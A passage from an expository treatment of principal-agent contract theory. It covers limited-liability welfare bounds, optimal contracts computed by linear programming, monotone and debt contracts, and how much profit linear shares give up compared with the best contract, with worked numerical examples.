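Balmaceda and colleagues (2016) put an upper limit on the damage. They divide the highest possible welfare by the welfare that results when the principal offers her most profitable contract, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. The agent chooses among E levels of effort. Besides risk neutrality and limited liability, they make three assumptions:

- A better result is always stronger evidence of higher effort.
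- Each further increase in the chance of the best result costs the agent at least as much per unit as the one before.
- As effort rises, welfare climbs to a single peak and then falls.

Under these assumptions, the ratio is at most E. With only two levels, idling and working, the cheapest contract that makes the agent work leaves him indifferent between the two, so his rent from working equals what he would net by idling under the same contract. The assumptions imply that this rent is at most the welfare from idling, so the principal's profit from work is at least the welfare that work adds. If she still prefers to let him idle, the added welfare is at most her profit from idling, which is at most the welfare from idling. Working therefore produces at most twice as much welfare as idling. With more levels, each step up adds at most the same amount again.

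They also prove a sharper limit. Write p₁ to p_E for the chance of the best result at each level of effort. The ratio is then at most

1 + (p₂ − p₁)/p₂ + … + (p_E − p_{E−1})/p_E,

which is never more than 1 + ln(p_E/p₁). If the highest effort makes the best result ten times as likely as the lowest effort does, the ratio is at most 3.3, however many levels lie between. In the earlier project, where idling succeeds with probability 1/4 and working with probability 3/4, the first formula gives 1 + (1/2)/(3/4) = 5/3. The project reaches this limit when success is worth 3. The principal then earns 0.75 whether the agent idles or works, and welfare is 0.75 if he idles and 1.25 if he works.

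The ratio can come arbitrarily close to the limit of E when each increase in effort multiplies the chance of the best result by a large factor. With five levels of effort, nearly four fifths of the possible welfare can be lost. But if the agent has several identical, independent tasks and either works or idles on each, the ratio stays below 2 however many tasks there are. Balmaceda and colleagues (2010) show that if welfare never falls as effort rises, E also limits the principal's own loss, measured as her profit without limited liability divided by her profit with it. They also find that with a minimum payment other than zero, the limit on lost welfare is still E if this minimum is no higher than the smallest reward, but there is no limit if it is higher.

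These worst cases do not show how much welfare a typical contract loses, and neither does the result for linear contracts. If the principal may offer only a share plus a fixed payment, the worst ratio is again E, provided that higher effort makes good results more likely and that each level of effort can be implemented by some linear contract. But Balmaceda and colleagues (2016) do not settle whether restricting the principal to linear contracts raises or lowers welfare in a particular case. They also concede that their optimal contract is implausible, because it pays the agent only for the best result. If the result could take any value in a range, the best one would have a probability of zero, and the bonus for it would have to be infinite.

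## The best nonlinear contract and why it is hard to use

In the three-action example, the best fixed share earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any shape earns her 3.5. If she knows every cost and probability, she can find the better contract with a method that economists usually credit to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983). For each action, she works out the cheapest way to make the agent choose it, and then she picks the action that leaves her the most profit.

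### One program for each action

Suppose she wants an action that costs the agent c and leads to reward x with probability F(x). Any other action has its own cost c′ and its own probabilities F′(x). She looks for the payments t(x) that

minimise Σ F(x)t(x)

subject to two conditions:

- Σ F(x)t(x) − c ≥ Σ F′(x)t(x) − c′ for every other action
- t(x) ≥ 0 for every reward

The sums run over all possible rewards, so the principal minimises her average payment. The first condition makes the action at least as good for the agent as any alternative, and the second is limited liability. No separate condition is needed for the agent to accept the contract, because the agent always has a costless action. This is a linear program, since the unknown payments enter only through weighted sums, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

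For action 3 in the example, the comparison with action 2 reads

1/6 · t(1) + 5/6 · t(7) − 2 ≥ 1/2 · t(1) + 1/2 · t(7) − 1,

which simplifies to t(7) ≥ t(1) + 3, the gap found earlier. The cheapest way to satisfy it is to pay 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then receives 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 on average, which covers his cost of 2 and also makes action 3 better for him than staying at home.

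| Action she wants | Cheapest payments for rewards 0, 1 and 7 | Average payment | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The best contract is therefore (0, 0, 3). A share of 1/2 also gets the agent to take action 3, but it costs 3 on average. It pays 0.5 for a reward of 1, which is more likely under action 2, so it has to pay 3.5 for a reward of 7 to keep the difference between the two payments at 3.

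### Which actions a contract can implement

Every linear program that minimizes a quantity has a dual, a second linear program that gives the highest provable lower bound on that quantity. In the example, multiplying t(7) − t(1) ≥ 3 by 5/6 gives 5/6 · t(7) − 5/6 · t(1) ≥ 2.5. Because payments cannot be negative, the average payment, 1/6 · t(1) + 5/6 · t(7), is at least as large as the left side, so no contract can implement action 3 for less than 2.5.

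In general, the dual puts a weight λ′ ≥ 0 on each alternative action and chooses the weights to

maximise Σ λ′(c − c′) subject to Σ λ′(F(x) − F′(x)) ≤ F(x) for every reward x,

where the sums now run over the alternative actions. In the example, the best weights are 5/2 on action 2 and 0 on action 1, which give 5/2 · (2 − 1) = 2.5.

If the lower limit can rise without bound, no payments satisfy the conditions, so no contract implements the action. Dütting and colleagues use this in their 2024 survey to prove a result that Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz published in 1991: no contract implements an action if and only if some random mix of the other actions produces every outcome with the same probabilities as that action, at a lower average cost.

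If such a mix exists, it earns the agent the same average payment as the action under any contract and costs less, so the agent prefers at least one action in the mix. For example, suppose idling always fails at no cost, moderate work succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.6, and hard work always succeeds at a cost of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between idling and hard work also succeeds half the time but costs only 0.5 on average, so no contract can get the agent to work moderately. Conversely, if no contract can get the agent to take an action, the weights from the dual, scaled to add up to 1, give such a mix.

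A fixed share fails much more often, because a mix can rule out the action just by matching its average reward, as in the earlier example where the rewards were 1, 3 and 6 with certainty.

### How many results carry a payment

With n actions, some best contract makes at most n − 1 positive payments, however many results are possible. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner, where at least as many conditions hold with equality as there are unknowns. With m results there are m unknown payments, but only n − 1 conditions compare actions. The others are t(x) ≥ 0, so at least m − n + 1 payments must be zero.

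This makes for odd contracts when there are many possible results. A salesperson with 20 products, each either sold or not, has more than a million possible results. If he has three possible actions, at least one best contract pays him for only one or two of these results.

### Paying for evidence

With two actions, a single payment is enough, and its place depends on the evidence. Suppose that idling is free and leads to result x with probability G(x), while working costs c and leads to it with probability F(x). If the principal pays only for x, the payment must be at least c/(F(x) − G(x)) to make work worthwhile. On average she then pays

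F(x) · c/(F(x) − G(x)) = c/(1 − G(x)/F(x)).

The expected payment is smallest when the principal pays for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, F(x)/G(x), which is how many times as likely the result is when the agent works as when he doesn't. Dütting and colleagues note in their 2026 introduction that the same rule covers the running example, where the only action besides 2 and 3 is to stay at home and produce nothing. A reward of 7 is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, and a reward of 1 is only a third as likely, so the principal pays for a reward of 7.

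The result with the highest ratio need not be the one with the highest reward. Suppose that the low, middle and high rewards have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 if the agent idles, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if the agent works, which costs the agent 1. Working makes the middle reward three times as likely, but the high reward only 1.25 times as likely. To get the agent to work, the principal can pay 5 whenever the middle reward occurs, which comes to 1.5 on average, or 10 whenever the high reward occurs, which comes to 5 on average. The principal therefore pays for the middle reward and gives the agent nothing for the high one, which often occurs even when the agent idles.

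The tutorial slides *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) take this to an extreme. If some result has a small probability ε when the agent works and never occurs when he idles, the principal can pay c/ε for that result and nothing otherwise. The agent earns exactly his cost c on average, and she keeps the whole welfare. But she has to know ε precisely. If she pays 1,000 for a result she believes occurs once in 1,000 times, and it occurs once in 1,100 times, an agent whose cost is 1 expects only 0.91 and idles.

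As Dütting and Talgam-Cohen explain, the reward is both the money the two parties divide and the principal's evidence of what the agent did. Only its role as evidence determines the shape of the best contract. A common assumption is that the likelihood ratio of a costlier action to a less costly one rises with the reward, so that higher rewards are stronger evidence of the costlier action. With two actions, the principal then pays only for the highest reward. With more actions, the assumption does not guarantee that she pays more for higher rewards.

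### When a better result pays less

Dütting and colleagues show this in their 2018 paper with a second example that satisfies the assumption and has four actions and six possible rewards.

| Action | Cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Expected reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
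| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 4.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5.09 | 2.89 |

The best contract implements action 3 with payments of about (0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04, 0) and earns the principal 2.95. The agent gets 3.93 for a reward of 5, about half as much for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2.

The payments have to keep the agent from slacking and also from taking action 4, which costs him 0.2 more than action 3 and raises the expected reward by only 0.1. Only action 4 can produce a reward of 5.2, so the principal pays nothing for it. Actions 1 and 2 never produce a reward of 5.1, but it is more likely under action 4 than under action 3, so she pays only a moderate amount for it. A reward of 5 is equally likely under actions 3 and 4 and less likely under the others, so she can pay a lot for it without favoring action 4 over action 3.

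The agent would soon learn to spoil his results, like the salesperson Dütting and colleagues mention who hides or cancels orders. If the agent can lower his result, he will turn 5.1 or 5.2 into 5 and collect 3.93 every time. He will then also take action 4, because its result is always at least 5. The principal ends up with 5 − 3.93 = 1.07 instead of 2.95.

### Monotone payments and Innes's debt contract

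To remove this temptation, the principal can restrict herself to monotone contracts, which never pay less for a better result. In the example, her best monotone contract pays 2.2 for any reward of 5 or more and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 4, his pay just covers his cost, and she earns 2.89, only 0.06 less than under the best unrestricted contract. The restriction also changes which actions she can implement. According to Dütting and colleagues, a monotone contract can implement an action unless some mix of the other actions costs less and is at least as likely to reach every reward level.

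But the bonus gives the agent a reason to inflate his result. If the reward is 4.9, he can add 0.1 of his own or borrowed money and collect 2.2. He would then take the costless action 1, top up the reward whenever it is 4.9, and net 0.525 on average, more than he would net from action 4. The principal's profit would fall to 1.49.

The contract is open to this trick because the principal's take falls from 4.9 to 2.8 when the reward rises from 4.9 to 5. Innes rules out such drops by requiring that what the principal keeps, x − t(x), never fall as x rises, so the agent's pay can never rise faster than the reward. Under this constraint, together with limited liability and the assumption that better results are stronger evidence of effort, the best contract is a debt contract, which pays the agent nothing up to a threshold and lets him keep everything above it. The principal would like to concentrate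 the payments on the best results, and this is the closest she can get given the limit on how fast the agent's pay can rise.

The four-action example shows how much each restriction costs her.

| Contract | Payments for 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Action taken | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of any shape | 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04, 0 | 3 | 2.95 |
| Best monotone | 0, 0, 0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | 4 | 2.89 |
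| Best under Innes's constraint | 0, 0, 2.55, 2.65, 2.75, 2.85 | 3 | 2.35 |
| Best fixed share, which is zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.01 |

The third contract is a debt of 2.35. The agent cannot gain by adding money to the reward, because an extra 0.1 raises his pay by exactly 0.1. He loses if he hides any of the reward.

Later work finds that the best contract has other shapes when the evidence follows a different pattern. In *The form of incentive contracts* (2012), the shape depends on a ratio that measures how much the principal gains by giving the agent incentives in each state of the world. The best contract is debt if the ratio rises with the state and a capped bonus if it falls.

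In corporate finance, where investors are the principal and a firm's managers the agent, Innes's result implies that firms should raise money only by borrowing, yet they also sell shares. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers an explanation. If the agent's capacity is limited, the best contract gives investors debt plus a fraction of the equity, so the agent keeps a fixed share of what is left after the debt is paid.

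### Two possible results

These difficulties disappear when there are only two possible results. Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal's best contract then pays only for the better result, however many actions the agent has. Paying for the worse result would cost her money and weaken the agent's incentive.

A positive fixed share pays nothing for the worse result only if that result is worth 0. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a free action always yields a reward of 1, and an action that costs the agent 4/3 always yields a reward of 3. The best contract pays 4/3 for a reward of 3 and nothing for a reward of 1, which leaves the principal 5/3.

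With a fixed share α, the costly action raises the agent's expected pay by 2α, so α must be at least 2/3 for the agent to choose it. The principal then pays 2 and keeps 1. She also earns 1 by paying nothing and accepting the free action, so the best fixed share earns her 1. She loses 2/3 because she also gives the agent that share of the one unit of reward she would have received under the free action.

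She can recover it by paying the share only on the improvement. A payment of 2/3 · (x − 1) is 0 for a reward of 1 and 4/3 for a reward of 3, the same as the best contract. This contract is affine, with a negative fixed sum, but no payment is ever negative. With two results, the best contract always pays a fixed share of the reward above that of the worse result.

### When the agent is slightly off

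The best contract usually leaves the agent indifferent between two or more actions, so it relies on him to break ties in the principal's favour. Under (0, 0, 3), he nets 0.5 from both action 2 and action 3. If he takes action 2, her profit is 2.5 instead of 3.5. In the four-action example, he is indifferent among all four actions, and if he takes action 1, her profit drops from 2.95 to 1.98. He may choose an action that is worse for her because his costs differ slightly from what she believes or because he misreads the contract.

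The best fixed share has the same weakness, but the principal can protect herself by setting the share slightly too high. Raising a payment in a nonlinear contract can backfire. If she adds 0.01 to the payment for a reward of 5.1 in the four-action example, the agent prefers action 4, because a reward of 5.1 is more likely under action 4 than under action 3.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, give a way to protect any contract. They measure money so that all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. They suppose that the agent may take any action whose payoff falls less than δ short of his best, and that he takes the one that is worst for the principal. She replaces each payment t(x) with

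(1 − √δ) · t(x) + √δ · x.

The new contract pays the agent the old payment t(x) plus a fraction √δ of what the principal would have kept, x − t(x), and it reduces her profit by at most 2√δ − δ.

The proof compares the action a that the agent took under the old contract with the action b that he takes under the new one:

1. Under the old contract, a was at least as good for him as b.
2. Under the new contract, each action also gives him √δ times the profit it would have brought her before.
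3. If b would have brought her at least √δ less than a, then a would now be better for him by at least √δ · √δ = δ, and he would not take b. So b would have brought her less than √δ below a.
4. She now keeps only a fraction 1 − √δ of the profit from b. She loses at most √δ by giving up the rest and at most (1 − √δ) · √δ through the worse action, which add up to 2√δ − δ.

Because of the square root, the principal's possible loss is much larger than δ. If δ is 0.0001, she loses at most about 0.02. If a mistake is worth one percent of the largest possible reward (δ = 0.01), she can lose up to nineteen percent of that reward. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct cases in which she loses almost this much even with the best contract that protects against such mistakes.

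In the three-action example the largest reward is 7, so the principal first has to divide all amounts by 7. Suppose the agent may fall up to 0.01 short of his best payoff in the original units. Then √δ is √(0.01/7), or about 0.038, and the payments change from (0, 0, 3) to about (0, 0.04, 3.15). Action 3 is now better for the agent than action 2 by 0.038, so he still chooses it, and the principal earns 3.37.

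She could do better by using what she knows about this particular case. Raising only the top payment, from 3 to 3.03, gives action 3 a lead of exactly 0.01, which is just enough, and earns her 3.475. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give a general method for finding the best protected contract. It tries every pair of actions as the agent's true best choice and the worst choice he might make instead, solving n + 1 linear programs for each pair. With 100 actions, that is about a million programs, all requiring the full table of costs and probabilities. The simple mixture requires only the original contract, the rewards, the scale and δ.

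## How much profit a fixed share gives up

The loss ratio of a task is the principal's profit from the best contract of any shape, divided by her profit from the best fixed share. A ratio of 1 means she loses nothing by offering a share, and a ratio of 2 means she earns half of what she could have. In the examples so far, the ratio has stayed below 2.

| Task | Profit from the best contract | Profit from the best share | Loss ratio |
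|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, rewards of 0, 1 and 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Four actions, six possible rewards | 2.95 | 2.01 | 1.47 |
| Two actions with certain rewards of 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Adjustable effort, success worth 1 and failure 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Dütting and colleagues worked out in 2018 how high the ratio can climb, fixing one feature of the task at a time:

- With n actions, the ratio is at most n, and some tasks come as close to n as one likes.
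- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of H.
- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of C.
- If only the number of possible results is fixed, at three or more, the ratio has no limit.

Each of the first three limits holds regardless of the other features. An agent who can choose any combination of 20 tasks has more than a million actions, so the limit of n is too large to be useful, but the ratio is still small if all the combinations bring in similar rewards.

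### Why the ratio is at most the number of actions

The proof follows the envelope from left to right and adds up the welfare gained along the way.

1. The agent's average pay has to cover his cost, so no contract earns the principal more than the welfare of the action he takes. Her best profit is therefore at most the highest welfare, which belongs to the last action on the envelope.
2. That welfare is the welfare of the first action on the envelope plus the gain at each critical share.
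3. Recall that the principal's profit jumps by exactly this gain at each critical share. It was not negative before the jump, so after the jump it is at least as large as the gain.
4. The first action costs nothing, so its welfare equals its expected reward, which the principal earns by paying a share of zero.
5. Every term in the sum is thus at most a profit that some share would earn her, and so at most the profit from the best share. With n actions, there are at most n terms.

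In the three-action example, the highest welfare of 4 is the sum of 0 from action 1, a gain of 3 at a share of 1/4 and a gain of 1 at a share of 1/2. The principal's profits at shares of 0, 1/4 and 1/2 are 0, 3 and 3, each at least as large as the matching gain. Action 1, staying at home, adds nothing to the sum, so only the other two actions count toward the bound, and the ratio for this task is at most 2. Actions that never reach the envelope do not count either.

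The proof compares the profit from the best share with the highest possible welfare, so its bound also applies to selling the project to the agent, which limited liability prevents. A principal who could sell the project would earn at most n times as much as she earns from the best share under limited liability.

### Rewards of similar size

To derive the limit for a range of rewards, we measure money so that the lowest expected reward is 1. We then group the actions on the envelope into buckets with expected rewards from 1 up to 2, from 2 up to 4, from 4 up to 8, and so on, and follow only the top action in each bucket.

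Welfare rises from one bucket's top action to the next. Let α be the share at which the agent would be indifferent between the two, and let R be the expected reward from the higher one. By the same reasoning as before, the welfare gain is at most (1 − α)R. The agent switches from the lower top action to the lowest-cost action in the higher bucket at a share α′ ≤ α, so the gain is also at most (1 − α′)R. At α′, the principal's profit is 1 − α′ times the lowest expected reward in the bucket. That reward is more than R/2, so the gain is at most twice her profit at α′. Each bucket therefore adds at most twice the profit from the best share.

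If the actions' expected rewards fall into K buckets, each spanning a factor of two, the highest welfare is at most 2K times the profit from the best fixed share. Expected rewards between 1 and 1,000 fall into ten buckets, so the ratio is at most 20 however many actions the agent has. If they are all within a factor of two of each other, there is one bucket and the best share earns at least half of the highest welfare. A similar but longer argument bounds the ratio by four times the number of cost doublings, counting from the cheapest action that costs anything.

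### A task on which every share earns at most 1

The ratio comes close to n only if the principal's profit is the same at every critical share and falls almost to zero before each jump. Dütting and colleagues construct tasks with this pattern. In the following task, each action leads to its reward with certainty.

| Action | Cost | Reward | Welfare | Critical share | Profit just below that share | Profit at that share |
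|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 |

The critical share is (8.1 − 0)/(10 − 1) = 0.9 for action 2 and (97.2 − 8.1)/(100 − 10) = 0.99 for action 3. The principal can therefore keep all of a reward of 1, a tenth of a reward of 10, or a hundredth of a reward of 100. Each option gives her a profit of 1, and no other share gives her more.

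The best contract pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing for any other reward. The agent then nets 0 from action 1 or action 3 and would lose 8.1 from action 2. He takes action 3, and the principal keeps 2.8, so the loss ratio is 2.8.

In the general construction, each reward is 1/ε times the one before, and each step raises welfare by 1 − ε. The example here uses ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the rewards are 1, 100 and 10,000, and the best contract earns 2.98 times as much as the best fixed share. With n actions, this ratio approaches n as ε shrinks. With ε = 1/2, the rewards double at each step, so ten actions have rewards from 1 to 512. The best contract then earns 5.5, while no fixed share earns more than 1. The ratio can therefore grow with the logarithm of the range of rewards.

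### Thin margins and clear evidence

The bad case occurs only when costs almost use up the rewards. Action 3 produces a reward of 100 at a cost of 97.2, which leaves a welfare of only 2.8, and the agent will take it only if he gets at least 99 percent of the reward. If the action cost him 95, the best contract would earn 5 and the best fixed share 3.44, a ratio of 1.45. If it cost him 90, the two profits would be 10 and 9. A salesperson whose main cost is his own time rarely has costs as high as 97 percent of his sales. A subcontractor who buys all the materials himself might, but the bad case also requires costs to rise in a particular way from one action to the next.

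In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues conclude that a fixed share falls far short only when the agent has many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. They add that few if any of the most popular versions of the model meet all these conditions, a judgement they repeat in their 2026 introduction. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) reports that the ratio also stops growing with the number of actions once the principal is slightly unsure of the agent's ability.

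The task is also unusual in that the reward reveals exactly what the agent did. Suppose the three actions kept their costs and average rewards but could only produce 0 or 100, with chances of 1, 10 and 100 percent of producing 100. Every fixed share would earn the same profit as before, because only the average rewards matter under a fixed share. But a fixed share is the best contract when there are only two possible results and one is worth nothing, so the loss ratio would be 1.

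Adding a third possible result is enough to make a fixed share give up profit again. Suppose action 3 produces 101 instead of 100 one time in a hundred. The principal can now pay 9,720 for a reward of 101 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay from action 3 is then 97.2, exactly his cost, and the principal earns 2.81 on average, compared with 1.01 from the best share. The same change works with any number of actions, so the ratio has no limit even with only three results. It also has no limit if better results are assumed to always be stronger evidence of costlier work, since all of these tasks satisfy that assumption.

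With only two results, the best contract earns the principal at most twice as much profit as the best share. The best contract pays the agent a share α of the amount by which the reward exceeds the lower reward, ℓ. Paying α of the whole reward gives the agent the same incentives and costs the principal αℓ more, which is at most ℓ. The best share therefore earns at most ℓ less than the best contract. It also earns at least ℓ, because a share of zero leaves her the whole reward.

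### Monotone contracts and debt

A fixed share can also do badly against contracts more ordinary than the one that pays 9,720 for one rare result. In the task with certain rewards of 1, 10 and 100, a debt contract with a threshold of 2.8 pays the agent 0, 7.2 and 97.2. The agent takes action 3, and the principal earns the full 2.8.

Debt does not always rescue her, however. Dütting and colleagues prove that even the best monotone contract can earn almost n − 1 times less than the best contract of any shape. Their construction adds an expensive and nearly worthless action. With four actions it looks like this:

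| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 100.1 | Chance of 100.2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The best contract pays 9,720 for a reward of 100.1 and nothing for any other reward, and it earns the principal 2.8. A monotone contract that paid 9,720 for 100.1 would have to pay at least as much for 100.2, and the agent would then take action 4 and collect at least 9,720 every time. To avoid this, a monotone contract has to pay nearly the same for the three highest rewards. The cheapest one that implements action 3 pays about 99 for a reward of 100 and about 102 for the two higher rewards. It earns the principal about 1, as does the best fixed share.

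Dütting and colleagues conclude that their results are largely the same for debt contracts, because debt contracts are monotone. In the worst case, even the best monotone contract does little better than a fixed share. Its loss can be as high as n − 1, compared with n for a fixed share.

### Losses in a standard model of effort

Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary tasks, so economists have also calculated the loss in particular models. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2009), in *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts*, consider an agent who has no wealth and dislikes risk. He gets utility 2√w from pay of w and disutility a² from effort of a. His output follows a gamma distribution, which is used for quantities that cannot be negative, and averages pa, where p measures how productive his effort is. The principal sells the output at a price of 1.

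| Productivity p | Best share | Profit from the best share | Profit from the best contract | Share's profit as a percentage of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.0086 | 0.0099 | 87 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.27 | 0.43 | 64 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.72 | 1.29 | 56 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.85 | 3.77 | 49 |
| 10 | 25% | 6.36 | 14.44 | 44 |
| 50 | 25% | 54.73 | 134.65 | 41 |

These losses are large, with a loss ratio of about 2 at a productivity of 4 and close to 2.5 at a productivity of 50. They arise in an ordinary model without the extreme costs of the bad case, but they are not directly comparable with losses in the risk-neutral model because the agent is risk-averse.

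The best share stays at 25 percent at every productivity. At the best share, the extra output from a small raise is worth just what the raise costs the principal, which is the case when

(percentage increase in effort for each one-percent increase in α) = α/(1 − α).

In this model the left side is 1/3 at every share and every productivity, so α is 1/4. The rule does not depend on the particular curves. In the earlier example of adjustable effort, where the agent's effort equals his share, the left side is 1, so the best share is 1/2.

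A more productive agent would justify much stronger incentives. The best contract provides them by paying nothing below a threshold and raising pay at an increasing rate above it. At a productivity of 2, the threshold is 1.22 and the agent's effort is 0.86, compared with only 0.48 under a 25 percent share.

The loss also changes with the agent's preferences. At a productivity of 2:

- An agent who is more averse to risk makes a share less profitable. If he values pay at 2w^0.1 instead of 2√w, the best share earns 38 percent of the best profit.
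- If effort costs him a instead of a², the share earns only 33 percent. If it costs him a^20, his effort is 0.79 under the share and 0.83 under the best contract, so there is little left to lose, and the share earns 95 percent.
- A good outside option helps a fixed share up to a point, because the principal then has to give the agent something in any case. The share's profit rises from 56 percent of the best with no outside option to 98 percent when the option is worth 1.4 in the agent's utility. When the option is worth 1.74, the principal has to give away almost the whole output, and the share earns her less than 1 percent of the best profit.

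### What a threshold adds

Adding a threshold to the fixed share recovers most of the lost profit. *On the Performance of Linear Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2007) studies the same kind of agent but uses "linear" more loosely, to include contracts that pay nothing up to a threshold and a fixed share of the output above it. At a productivity of 4, the best such contract pays nothing for the first 4.09 units of output and 87.9 percent of everything beyond them.

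| Contract at a productivity of 4 | Agent's effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of any shape | 1.26 | 3.77 |
| Threshold of 4.09, then 87.9% | 1.24 | 3.73 |
| 25% of everything | 0.62 | 1.85 |

The contract with a threshold earns 99 percent of the best profit, while a pure share earns 49 percent. An agent who works hard rarely produces very little, so the threat of no pay for low output costs the principal almost nothing. The best contract still pays far more than the threshold contract at high outputs. But output exceeds 12 with a probability of less than 1.5 percent under either contract, and payments that the principal almost never makes hardly affect the agent's effort or her profit.

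Bose and colleagues then calculated the loss for many combinations of productivity, risk aversion, effort cost and outside option. The best contract with a threshold always earned at least 90 percent of the best profit when productivity was at least 1, and more than 97 percent when it was at least 10. At a productivity of 0.1, where very low outputs are common even when the agent works hard, the lowest figure was 82 percent. In the published version, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2011) report that the figure is generally at least 95 percent, provided that the agent's effort is not too unproductive.

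The 2007 calculations leave out tasks in which the principal's best profit is less than a tenth of the agent's outside option, and the losses on those tasks can be larger. More importantly, the figures of 90 and 95 percent do not apply to a pure share, meaning a commission that starts with the first sale. The comparable figures for a pure share, from the 2009 paper, fall from 92 percent to 41 percent as productivity rises. Bose and colleagues also cite an estimate by Christopher Ferrall and Bruce Shearer (1999) that a coal-mining firm gave up about half of its attainable profit by paying a linear bonus.

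The gap between a share and a threshold can also be small. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) considers an investor who pays an agent to assess a project that will return 0, 1 or 2 for each unit invested. In a numerical example, a threshold contract raises the investor's net payoff by about 9 percent over the best linear share. The agent assesses the project with complete accuracy under the threshold contract, but with an accuracy of 0.75 under the share, because the share also pays for results that reveal little about his work. The paper proves that the investor's payoff from the threshold contract is never more than twice the payoff from the best linear share in its model.

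### Sharing costs instead of rewards

In procurement, the principal is a buyer who shares the supplier's cost. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, study a supplier who knows how costly the work is for him and can lower that cost through effort. The buyer sees only the final cost. If she reimburses all of it, he has no reason to economise. If she pays a fixed price, he keeps every saving, but a price high enough for a high-cost supplier gives a low-cost one a large profit.

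Under linear cost sharing, the buyer pays a fixed sum plus a fraction of the cost. The supplier can choose between this and full reimbursement, so a supplier with high costs never has to turn the work down. Suppose the supplier's cost before effort is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 14, and lowering it by y costs him y²/4 in effort. With full reimbursement, the buyer pays 12 on average.

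| What the buyer offers besides full reimbursement | Average saving to the buyer | Percentage of the best saving |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed price of 10 | 0.125 | 75 |
| 7.11 plus a third of the cost | 0.148 | 89 |
| The best contract of any complexity | 0.167 | 100 |

Under the cost-sharing offer, the supplier bears two thirds of his cost and lowers it by 4/3. Under the fixed price, he bears all of it and lowers it by 2, which is the efficient amount, but he accepts only if his initial cost is at most 11. He accepts cost sharing if his initial cost is at most 11.33, so it yields some savings from suppliers who would reject the fixed price.

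William Rogerson published the 75 percent figure for the fixed price in 2003. It depends on high costs being no more likely than low ones. Chu and Sappington calculate a case where high costs are much more likely and the range of costs is wide. In that case, the fixed price secures less than 20 percent of the best saving, while cost sharing secures 80 percent. For every cost distribution in the family they consider, cost sharing secures more than 2/e, or about 73 percent, of the best saving.

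These percentages measure the saving compared with full reimbursement, so they look worse than they would as fractions of the buyer's total bill. In the numerical version, the best contract lowers the average payment to 11.83, and cost sharing lowers it to 11.85.

### Choosing a contract with these ratios

A principal who knows the average reward and cost of every action can calculate a limit for her own problem instead of using the general limit of n. She divides the highest welfare by the profit from her best share, and no contract can earn more than that many times the share's profit. She does not need to know the probability of any particular result. In the three-action example, the limit is 4/3. Her best share earns 3, so no contract can earn more than 4, and the best one earns 3.5. In the four-action example, the limit is 2.99/2.01, or 1.49, and the true ratio is 1.47.

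The worst-case ratios are a poor guide to the choice between a fixed share and a threshold. The limits of n and n − 1 make a fixed share look almost as good as any other monotone contract, but in the model of Bose and colleagues, adding a threshold doubles the principal's profit. A principal whose agent rarely does badly when he works hard has good reason to consider a threshold.

The ratio can be high even when the loss is small in money terms. In the bad case, the principal gives up 1.8 by offering a share, a large part of her possible profit but less than 2 percent of the reward of 100. To earn that extra 1.8, she has to know the agent's cost very precisely. If action 3 costs him 97.3 instead of 97.2, a payment of 97.2 for a reward of 100 no longer covers it. He takes action 1, and she earns 1, the same as if she had promised him nothing.

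## The guarantee a fixed share gives when the agent has unknown options

So far, the principal has known everything the agent could do. Real principals rarely do. A company may know what a salesperson can earn for it by visiting shops, but not whether he could get half as many orders by answering emails from home. Carroll built his 2015 model around this kind of ignorance.

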